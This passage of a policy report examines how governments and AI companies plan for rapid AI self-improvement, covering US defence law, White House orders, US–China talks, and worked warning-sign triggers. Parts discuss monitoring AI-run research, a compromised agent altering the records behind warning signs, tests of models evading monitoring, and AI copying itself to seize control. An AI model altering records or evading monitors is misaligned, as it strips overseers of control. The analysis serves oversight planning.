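The second duty allows the committee to study AI self-improvement but does not require it to. It lists AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chip designs, along with any other technology the committee considers appropriate, so the committee could add automated AI research without a new law.

Congress also left AGI undefined. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier draft defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Without that definition, officials who would rather avoid the subject can choose one so demanding that AGI looks decades away.

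The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

It isn't clear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the committee doesn't exist. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a briefing within 60 days.

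Basumallik and colleagues think the committee has a real chance of doing useful work, because the Pentagon has used similar committees to push through changes in software and autonomous systems. But Congress gave this one no staff or budget of its own. It may meet only three or four times before the report is due, and its busy members may delegate the work to subordinates who can't settle hard disagreements. The law also doesn't require the committee to produce anything in the eleven months after the report.

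The schedule looks slow compared with how fast AI may improve. If the length of tasks that Anthropic's models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about tenfold between the law's passage and the report's deadline, and about 1.7-fold between quarterly meetings. In the earlier example of strongly accelerating research, the leader pulled far ahead in about five months, which leaves time for one or two meetings. A body that meets every three months can watch the evidence and prepare options, but somebody else would have to respond to changes that fast.

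Section 1533 of the same law also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments in January 2028. The method covers major systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used only for research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

### A proposal that names self-improvement

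In June 2026 a member of the House of Representatives proposed adding an AGI Preparedness Initiative, under the chief digital and AI officer, to the 2027 defence bill (Harrigan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields, including self-improvement. It would also require the Pentagon to define tiers of AGI, based partly on how well a system can do the research that produces more powerful AI.

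Section 1535 mainly calls for policies and analysis, while Harrigan's amendment would change the military's plans. The Pentagon would run war games on AGI, then write response plans for working with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in a crisis. It would look for gaps in its legal powers and staff. Within a year, it would need a plan for incorporating the findings into its contingency plans, campaign plans and allocation of forces. This is close to the contingency branch that seems best suited to fast self-improvement.

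The amendment also addresses the shortage of people who understand both AI and defence. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level training or similar experience in the field, and they could spend 90 days or more working at a leading AI company. A separate group of analysts would follow China's progress towards AGI and keep a classified database of its military AI programmes.

Two of the proposals could alarm Beijing. One would have the Pentagon consider handling the most dangerous AI under rules like those for nuclear secrets. The other would have it assess the value of running its own secure, centralised project to build AGI. Assessing a project is a long way from starting one, but a rival looking for evidence of a secret race to superintelligence would find some in this proposal.

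Harrigan's amendment would have legal force only if Congress put it in the final act. When Basumallik and colleagues described the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 bill in July, they mentioned provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement, AI agents, incident reporting and adversaries' AI, but no AGI initiative.

### A one-year view of the powers

American intelligence agencies publicly rank the AI powers each year in the Annual Threat Assessment. The 2026 edition calls China the "most capable competitor" of the United States in AI and describes AI as a defining technology of the century, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The 2025 edition said China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, as Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reported.

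Both judgements describe two main powers, with the United States ahead. They can't show whether China is catching up, because the first is about China's abilities and the second is about its aims. The phrase "most capable competitor" would fit a rival three months or three years behind, so it gives planners China's rank but not the size of the US lead.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's assessment (2026) covers the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", so it isn't meant for long-range planning. Global Trends looked further ahead until ODNI closed the group that produced it. Its last edition, published in 2021, described five possible worlds in 2040. In one, the United States and China traded heavily while competing for leadership, and in another the world split into several blocs. Planners need such comparisons when asking whether two powers or many will compete.

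The Steering Committee's work on "multiple time horizons" comes closest to replacing Global Trends, but the committee serves the Pentagon, has no permanent staff, and closes at the end of 2027. Readers could also check old editions of Global Trends against what happened, but a single report has no earlier editions to check.

### Orders from the White House

President Trump's orders describe a race that the United States must win. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, he wrote that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* that November, Trump (2025) compared a programme for using AI in science to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

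The Pentagon turned this view into something close to a planning assumption. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 says the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. Kraus reports that the strategy also tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and that it created a board to remove whatever slows AI down. Officials can correct their mistakes as they go if AI improves gradually, but imperfect alignment could be a larger danger than moving too slowly if AI improves very fast. The strategy therefore depends on how fast AI will improve, which planners have not settled.

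An executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) aims for "global AI dominance" and protection against theft by adversaries. It widens government oversight of advanced models for national security, but participation is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A company whose research suddenly sped up could therefore decline to take part.

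Three days later, the White House issued its main instruction to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", but most of the memorandum is about buying and using AI. Agencies must give their staff the best commercial models quickly, plan secure computing centres, and help companies protect their models from distillation and theft. Because the stated aim sounds like the decisive strategic advantage in theories of superintelligence, a Chinese analyst who read only that part could easily think the memorandum was more ambitious than it is.

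Some of the memorandum's orders would help in a crisis caused by fast AI self-improvement, although it doesn't mention such a crisis. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including chips, models, uses and policies. Officials must also start forming a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on.

NSPM-11 also affects how analysts should measure American strength. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable, withhold or secretly alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend. If agencies achieve this, which will require companies to agree to such terms, analysts will have more reason to count company models as state power than they had during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

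NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. Biden's version told government testers to check, among other things, whether AI models could automate the development of other dangerous models. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such instruction. It ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could cover the subject, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

### The Accord and the task force

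On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI where the law allows, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains. Readers of the Steering Committee's report may therefore have to tell from context whether a passage is about present AI or AI far beyond human ability.

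In the one-page Accord, the companies promise four layers of controls and audits, including checks by their own staff, an outside firm and the board of directors, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but El Cronista notes that they seem to have no legal force.

In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The White House's list of milestones doesn't include telling the government when AI speeds up a company's own research. Auditors might notice a speed-up, but they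 work for the company and might not report it to the government.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter is mostly about domestic risks, such as those to banks, power, transport, farming and water supplies, rather than superintelligence or the rivalry with China.

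The task force has 120 days to report to the president, so its deadline is the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It will consider standards for advanced models, the possible harm from too much regulation, and whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The reported topics don't include a duty to report fast progress in AI research, though it would fit with the other reporting duties under consideration.

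Democrats in Congress doubt that the task force can do much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress. This matters for long-range planning because the next president could abolish the task force and drop the Accord in a day. Even Section 1535, which does have congressional authority, lasts only two years.

### No plan to slow down

Washington's response to calls for a slowdown is also a kind of planning decision. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed a slowdown. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament" and said that the American technology sector would stay ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico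 that the United States could not lose this race, Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* reports.

In an October interview, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, gave the usual reason. He said there was no "magical kill switch", because adversaries would keep advancing the technology even if the United States slowed down (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against the joint slowdown that models of a mutual pause examine. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for negotiations with China on a joint slowdown, and on 23 September he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards exist.

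These remarks have no legal force, but together they show that officials assume, as a baseline, that American AI will advance as fast as companies can manage and that China won't stop. Stanley's post also gives him a seat on the Steering Committee, so he must help write its policy on AGI, and he has already ruled out one of the options.

Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organisation. He said the department can be very good at assessing risks but has so far avoided its responsibility to assess those of AI. Nobody can properly judge his criticism until the Steering Committee's report appears.

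### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces.

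Trump made it clear that this was not a step towards a pause, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said the country led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two. Most published estimates are closer to seven months. A government that planned on an eighteen-month lead but had only seven months would have eleven fewer months than it expected to make its AI safe.

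Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

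Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ, and the safest reading is that the two governments agreed to keep talking. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

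The incident channel is the most useful result for a planner, but its value depends on details the two governments haven't published. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says the channel could help if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, since it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not an attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game faced a similar problem.

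Fast self-improvement might not count as an incident, because an American laboratory's research could become ten times faster without anything breaking or anyone being hacked. Neither government has publicly promised to tell the other about such a speedup, and Trump's remark that he is "not looking to open it up" suggests that Washington would not disclose one.

### China's official texts

Chinese leaders talk more about controlling AI than about winning. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, at the White House in September, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks.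 Both governments describe their aim as "strategic stability", a term from nuclear diplomacy that suits a world of two leading powers.

China's plans are more competitive than what it says at summits. The 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is probably part of what American intelligence had in mind in 2025. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, said that the country should attach importance to developing AGI. The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) put more weight on spreading AI through the economy, under the slogan "AI Plus", and on better rules for it.

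The clearest official Chinese warning about loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. It lists the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The committee issued a second version a year later and added preventing loss of control to its principles. The listed risk is not quite self-improvement, because a system can copy itself without getting better. The framework is guidance for developers and regulators, and does not set out what China's armed forces should plan for.

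These texts fit the view that Beijing is not racing for superintelligence but takes AGI more seriously than it used to. They are weak evidence, though, because a government that was secretly racing would have good reason to publish the same things.

### Europe and the middle powers

The European Union has written the most specific rules about self-improvement. The AI Act of 2024 notes that powerful general-purpose models might copy themselves or train other models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice on how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Under the code, companies must assess the risk of loss of control, and the capabilities they should consider include self-improvement and the automation of AI research.

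A company that follows the code therefore has to examine what the American instructions leave out, but only as a product safety problem. The code covers what a model could do to the public, not what Europe should do if an American or Chinese developer pulled far ahead. Following the code is voluntary, though the duties in the Act are binding.

The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is something like a stress test, and the AI Security Institute's measurements of open models are something like a watch item, but ministers have not committed to any of the scenarios. Canada's Privy Council Office helped hold the Ottawa workshop, but the workshop's report is not government policy.

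South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Few official aims specify a number of powers, and this one implies that the first two places are taken. It does not say how countries would be ranked. South Korea was already third by number of notable models released in 2025, but under the frontier test it would have to catch up with two countries that spend far more.

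The table lists the texts that matter most to a planner.

| Document | Date | Picture of the powers | AGI or self-improvement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress, Section 1535 | December 2025 | The US and unnamed adversaries | AGI, but not self-improvement | Yes, on the Pentagon, until the end of 2027 |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, threat assessment | March 2026 | China is the most capable competitor | Looks mainly one year ahead | No, it informs policy |
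| White House, NSPM-11 | June 2026 | The US ahead of all adversaries | Neither, in the public text | Yes, on federal agencies |
| Harrigan's amendment | June 2026 | The US against China and others | Both | No, a proposal |
| Trump–Xi incident channel | September 2026 | Two powers | "Incidents", with no published definition | Political promise |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Not its subject | Audits and controls on models | No, voluntary |
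| Super Intelligence Force charter | October 2026 | The US leads and should stay ahead | Neither, in the reported topics | Report due in 120 days |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 | Not its subject | Self-copying and loss of control | No, guidance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2024 and 2025 | Not their subject | Self-improvement and automated AI research | Act yes, code voluntary |
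| UK *AI Scenarios 2030* | Scenarios for 2030 | Varies with international cooperation | Rapid acceleration in some scenarios | No |

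## Choosing warning signs and prepared responses

None of these official texts sets out what a government would do in the week it learned that AI research had sharply sped up. A contingency branch for fast self-improvement has to specify in advance which signs officials watch, who gets the evidence, what level triggers a decision, who makes that decision, and what the government does next.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to choose warning signs and prepare responses, using methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. In its first scenario, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast. The next makes it about ten times as fast, and the company, afraid of being overtaken, uses that model to develop its successors. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. Officials have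 heard of intelligence explosions but consider them a lower priority than China and AI-enabled weapons.

Wasil and colleagues wanted a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, government auditors inside the companies, an emergency unit, regular drills, and written plans with triggers. Some of this now exists, though much of it is outside government. METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic, but METR is a nonprofit with no power to give orders. California protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, some officials practise in RAND's games, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up an incident channel. The written plans are still missing, and IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that the US government and the leading companies have not agreed on any guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

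### What to watch

The most obvious warning sign is the share of AI research that AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its model research and development. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure depends on which tasks the company counts. Epoch AI has drafted a list of AI research tasks in six categories, because analysts otherwise tend to extrapolate from whatever is easiest to measure.

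The percentage of work automated also makes it hard to see how quickly the final stage could come, because the last tasks to be automated add the most speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, but going from 90 to 95 percent would double its speed. Officials would do better to base the warning level on the share of work people still do, for example when it falls below a fifth.

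Compute given to AI-run experiments is harder to exaggerate, because chips are expensive and companies keep records of their use. IFP wants companies to disclose how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to experiments designed by people. But if an AI proposes fifty experiments and a researcher picks five, the company could count those five as designed by either one. The compute figures also don't show whether the AI's experiments were any good.

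Outsiders can see the time between model generations without anyone's permission. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, reports that new models came every six to nine months before reasoning models arrived and every three to four months afterwards. Automated research might produce a noticeably better model every month or two, but companies might not change their version numbers that often. Release dates can also mislead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 seven weeks later, on 9 November, but the two belong to different product lines. Anthropic had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. A company that grew more cautious as its research sped up would look slower from outside.

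These signs all concern speed or automation, but a government may care more about control. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the danger is letting AI develop its successors with little practical human oversight, and that the public debate confuses this with any use of AI to improve AI. A laboratory could work five times as fast while people still check every important step, and it could also keep its old pace while nobody understands the changes. IFP's list of useful data includes how often people review or step in on each type of task. That comes closer to measuring control, though it would also count reviews in which an engineer approves everything without careful checking.

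### Secrecy and chips abroad

A government can't put evaluators inside a rival's laboratories, so it has to look for indirect signs, which can include a halt in publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that the research had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging a bomb project. But American AI companies also publish less than they used to. IFP notes that OpenAI published the design and training method of GPT-3 in 2020, and that such disclosure is now minimal. Commercial rivalry explains much of that change, so a Chinese company that stopped publishing might only be protecting its business.

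Unusual chip use is better evidence but harder to collect. Satellites and heat sensors can find a large data centre, and supply-chain records can help analysts estimate how many chips it holds, but none of these sources shows what the chips are computing. The rival may also be using a data centre in another country. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

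IFP wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the FBI to form a joint organisation that studies Chinese technology. Its analysts would have access to all the raw intelligence on it and would warn leaders when Chinese AI posed an imminent risk. The agencies would also track large amounts of foreign compute, much as they track nuclear material. The proposal is sensible, but recruiting sources and building the systems would take time, so preparations have to start early.

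### Who would see the signs at home

In RAND's October paper, Sarma and colleagues find that neither the frontier laboratories nor the leading hardware vendors systematically report how much research they have automated, how much compute AI-directed experiments receive, or how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas generated by AI. A government could therefore count on seeing little of this information. Anthropic announced its 26 percent figure voluntarily and is not obliged to publish the next one.

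CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see current AI tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see them as mundane. Officials who disagreed in this way would also disagree about whether a trigger had gone off. Shared categories would help, and Sarma and colleagues offer a taxonomy of activity relevant to self-improvement.

The RAND paper also warns that AI agents inside a laboratory have a trusted employee's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. A compromised agent might also be able to alter the records the company uses to calculate its warning signs, so outside evaluators should keep their own copies.

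Sarma and colleagues look for policies that perform well across a range of paths AI might take, and IFP applies a similar test. IFP's plan responds to a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research. IFP accepts only measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks turned out to be small, and that wouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. It arrives at 23 recommendations, of which these are the main ones:

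| Body | What IFP wants it to do |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Publish data on automated research and its risks |
| Congress | Fund CAISI, require reports on risk management and incidents, protect whistleblowers, tighten chip controls |
| White House | Make clear which agency does what, with the Commerce Department leading on frontier AI |
| CAISI | Write guidelines and risk thresholds, place staff in companies, help lead work on verification |
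| Intelligence agencies | Track Chinese AI and foreign compute, protect American companies from spies |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Close gaps in export controls and keep a register of AI chips |
| DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Fund research on verification |
| US negotiators | Work on joint guidelines with China |

IFP now wants CAISI to get at least $84 million a year, the amount it earlier proposed along with a staff of 184, or about $457,000 per person. That minimum is about 4 percent of the $2 billion a year that a plan was worth in the earlier invented example. IFP thinks CAISI's independence matters more than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a cabinet member or a senior White House official.

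To set the threshold, CAISI would consult widely and specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move chips and researchers to safety work, to defences such as better cybersecurity, or to wider use of existing AI. IFP does not think present automation justifies this. It mainly wants officials and companies to work through the decision before they face it.

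The weak point is that the evidence depends on companies sharing it voluntarily. IFP asks employees to encourage their companies to share more data on automation and to promote openness through industry bodies, but it does not recommend a legal duty to publish the data. Companies might stop sharing just when the data became most valuable to competitors. Requiring them to report the figures confidentially to CAISI would avoid most of that problem.

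The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would partly meet this need. It would require reports on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate AI research. The condition "when unprompted" could exclude most of the cases that matter, because researchers usually ask the AI to do the work.

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to hold a dialogue, and IFP recommends using it to draft guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to discuss how each side could verify the other's conduct. The same plan would increase spying on Chinese laboratories and tighten chip controls, which in the best case might stretch the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. Chinese leaders could reasonably wonder whether the talks were meant to keep them calm while their country fell behind. IFP replies that a longer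 lead gives the United States time and leverage, and that the United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements while competing in everything else. Verification of AI agreements is much less mature, and by IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on it.

### What happened to Anthropic's threshold

Companies have more experience than governments with setting AI thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected and its overall pace rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out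 that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research.

Relying on expectations can give earlier warning, because an observed doubling takes several models to confirm. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, thirteen months before Anthropic's announcement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has admitted that it did not always notice a significant acceleration at once and might miss one in future. The disadvantage is that a company could avoid reaching its own threshold by lowering its expectations.

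Under its earlier, firmer policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that rule in February 2026. One executive argued that promises by a single company made little sense while competitors raced ahead, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises risk reports every three to six months, and senior leaders and the board can veto big advances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time, which would mean that meeting the threshold forced Anthropic to do very little.

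On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company would voluntarily wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future models. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, during which it fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

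The length of the wait matters a great deal. In the earlier example with strong returns to research (r = 2), six doublings of software efficiency take about 18 months. If each doubling needs a new model, a 14-day wait per model adds less than three months, while a 90-day wait adds nearly 18. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time for each doubling, however fast research becomes. The real delay would be smaller because older models could continue the research during each wait.

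Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also points out that safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic decides what counts as such research. The first objection is a little too strong, because evaluators inside the company could check the dates, and Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. The second is harder to answer, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

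Anthropic chose the test, judged whether it had met it, and decided what would follow. The main lesson for a government is to specify each threshold together with the response to crossing it, and to have the measuring done by someone who won't bear the consequences of the result.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders instead want a shared numerical limit. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, measured mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is on average about as uncertain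 as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They add that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether others were being as careful.

The idea's strengths are that laboratories already track loss and that loss measures the model whether people or AI did the research behind it. But the proposal can't yet serve as a trigger. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't settle where the first limit lies, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

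Kaplan objected that a limit on loss could stop the wrong model. His comparison, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, uses OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but anyone can check this example against OpenAI's published loss figures.

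A limit would also give developers close to it a reason to make their loss look high, when they normally want it to look low. A company could measure loss on text its model predicts badly, or stop pretraining just above the limit and get the remaining capability from reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks the second option would be dangerous in itself, because flawed practice tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

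Small errors would also matter, because OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. An error of 0.03 in comparing two companies would shift the limit by more than two months of progress. Pachocki admits that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that near it a small improvement would mean a larger jump in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps.

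A trigger such as a compute threshold can go out of date. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the company. A developer would find it harder to game all of these at once, but someone has to decide what to do when the results conflict. Altman and Brockman would have companies agree on the standards, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation.

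### Three triggers worked out

Officials can choose a response by comparing its cost in a false alarm, F, with the loss it would prevent in a real one, M. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

F/(F + M)

The figures in this table are invented for a country that hosts a frontier company:

| Sign | Level | First-week response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed one |
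|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, measured by evaluators inside the company | Three times the pace of early 2025, or the company expects this within six months | Ministers meet within 48 hours, and the newest model stays out of capability research for 14 days | $300 million | $20 billion |
| Human review of AI's research | People review fewer than one in ten of AI's changes to the next model | Inspectors check that staff can stop the agents, and security officials look for tampering | $20 million | $5 billion |
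| Secrecy and chip use abroad | A rival laboratory stops releasing models for three months and moves 100,000 chips from public services to unknown work | Intelligence agencies report, companies tighten their security, and diplomats ask questions through the incident channel | $1 billion, mostly from damaged relations | $20 billion |

Under the formula, the first response is worth making if the chance of a real emergency is above 1.5 percent, the second if it is above 0.4 percent, and the third if it is above about 5 percent.

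Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that fast self-improvement is under way, and that each sign appears 80 percent of the time when it is and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. After one sign, the chance that the emergency is real rises to about 30 percent, which justifies all three responses. Ordering every company to stop frontier research would require a chance above 50 percent if it cost $200 billion in a false alarm and prevented a $200 billion loss in a real emergency, so one sign would not justify it. Two independent signs would raise the chance to 77 percent, but a government that always waited for both would miss 36 percent of real emergencies, compared with 20 percent if it relied on one. It should therefore take the cheap steps after one sign and keep the expensive ones for two. Signs that draw on the same company's data aren't independent, so they shouldn't count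 as two.

With three independent signs, at least one would give a false alarm in about 27 percent of ordinary years. False alarms would cost an average of $132 million a year. More than three quarters of that comes from the foreign sign, so asking Beijing quietly is much better than accusing it publicly. Ministers who had experienced two false alarms might also ignore the third. One safeguard is to make each first-week measure lapse on a fixed date unless ministers renew it.

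The threefold threshold is a compromise. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already about twofold, with a wide margin of error, so this trigger could go off by mistake. A tenfold threshold would avoid that, but in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the company is already losing control by then.

Delay is the other risk. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and a company that reported only once a quarter could add three months before the assessment started. In the r = 2 example, the leader pulled far ahead in about five months. The evaluators therefore need to be inside the company before the alarm, with permission to call the responsible official directly. That official should be able to start the first-week measures alone, but ministers should decide on anything longer or more expensive.

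A country without a frontier company can't use the first two signs and may see little of the third. It would depend on what its allies chose to share. IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines and verification. Through that work, a country without a frontier company could ask the American or British institute to promise to notify it when one of the institute's own triggers is met.
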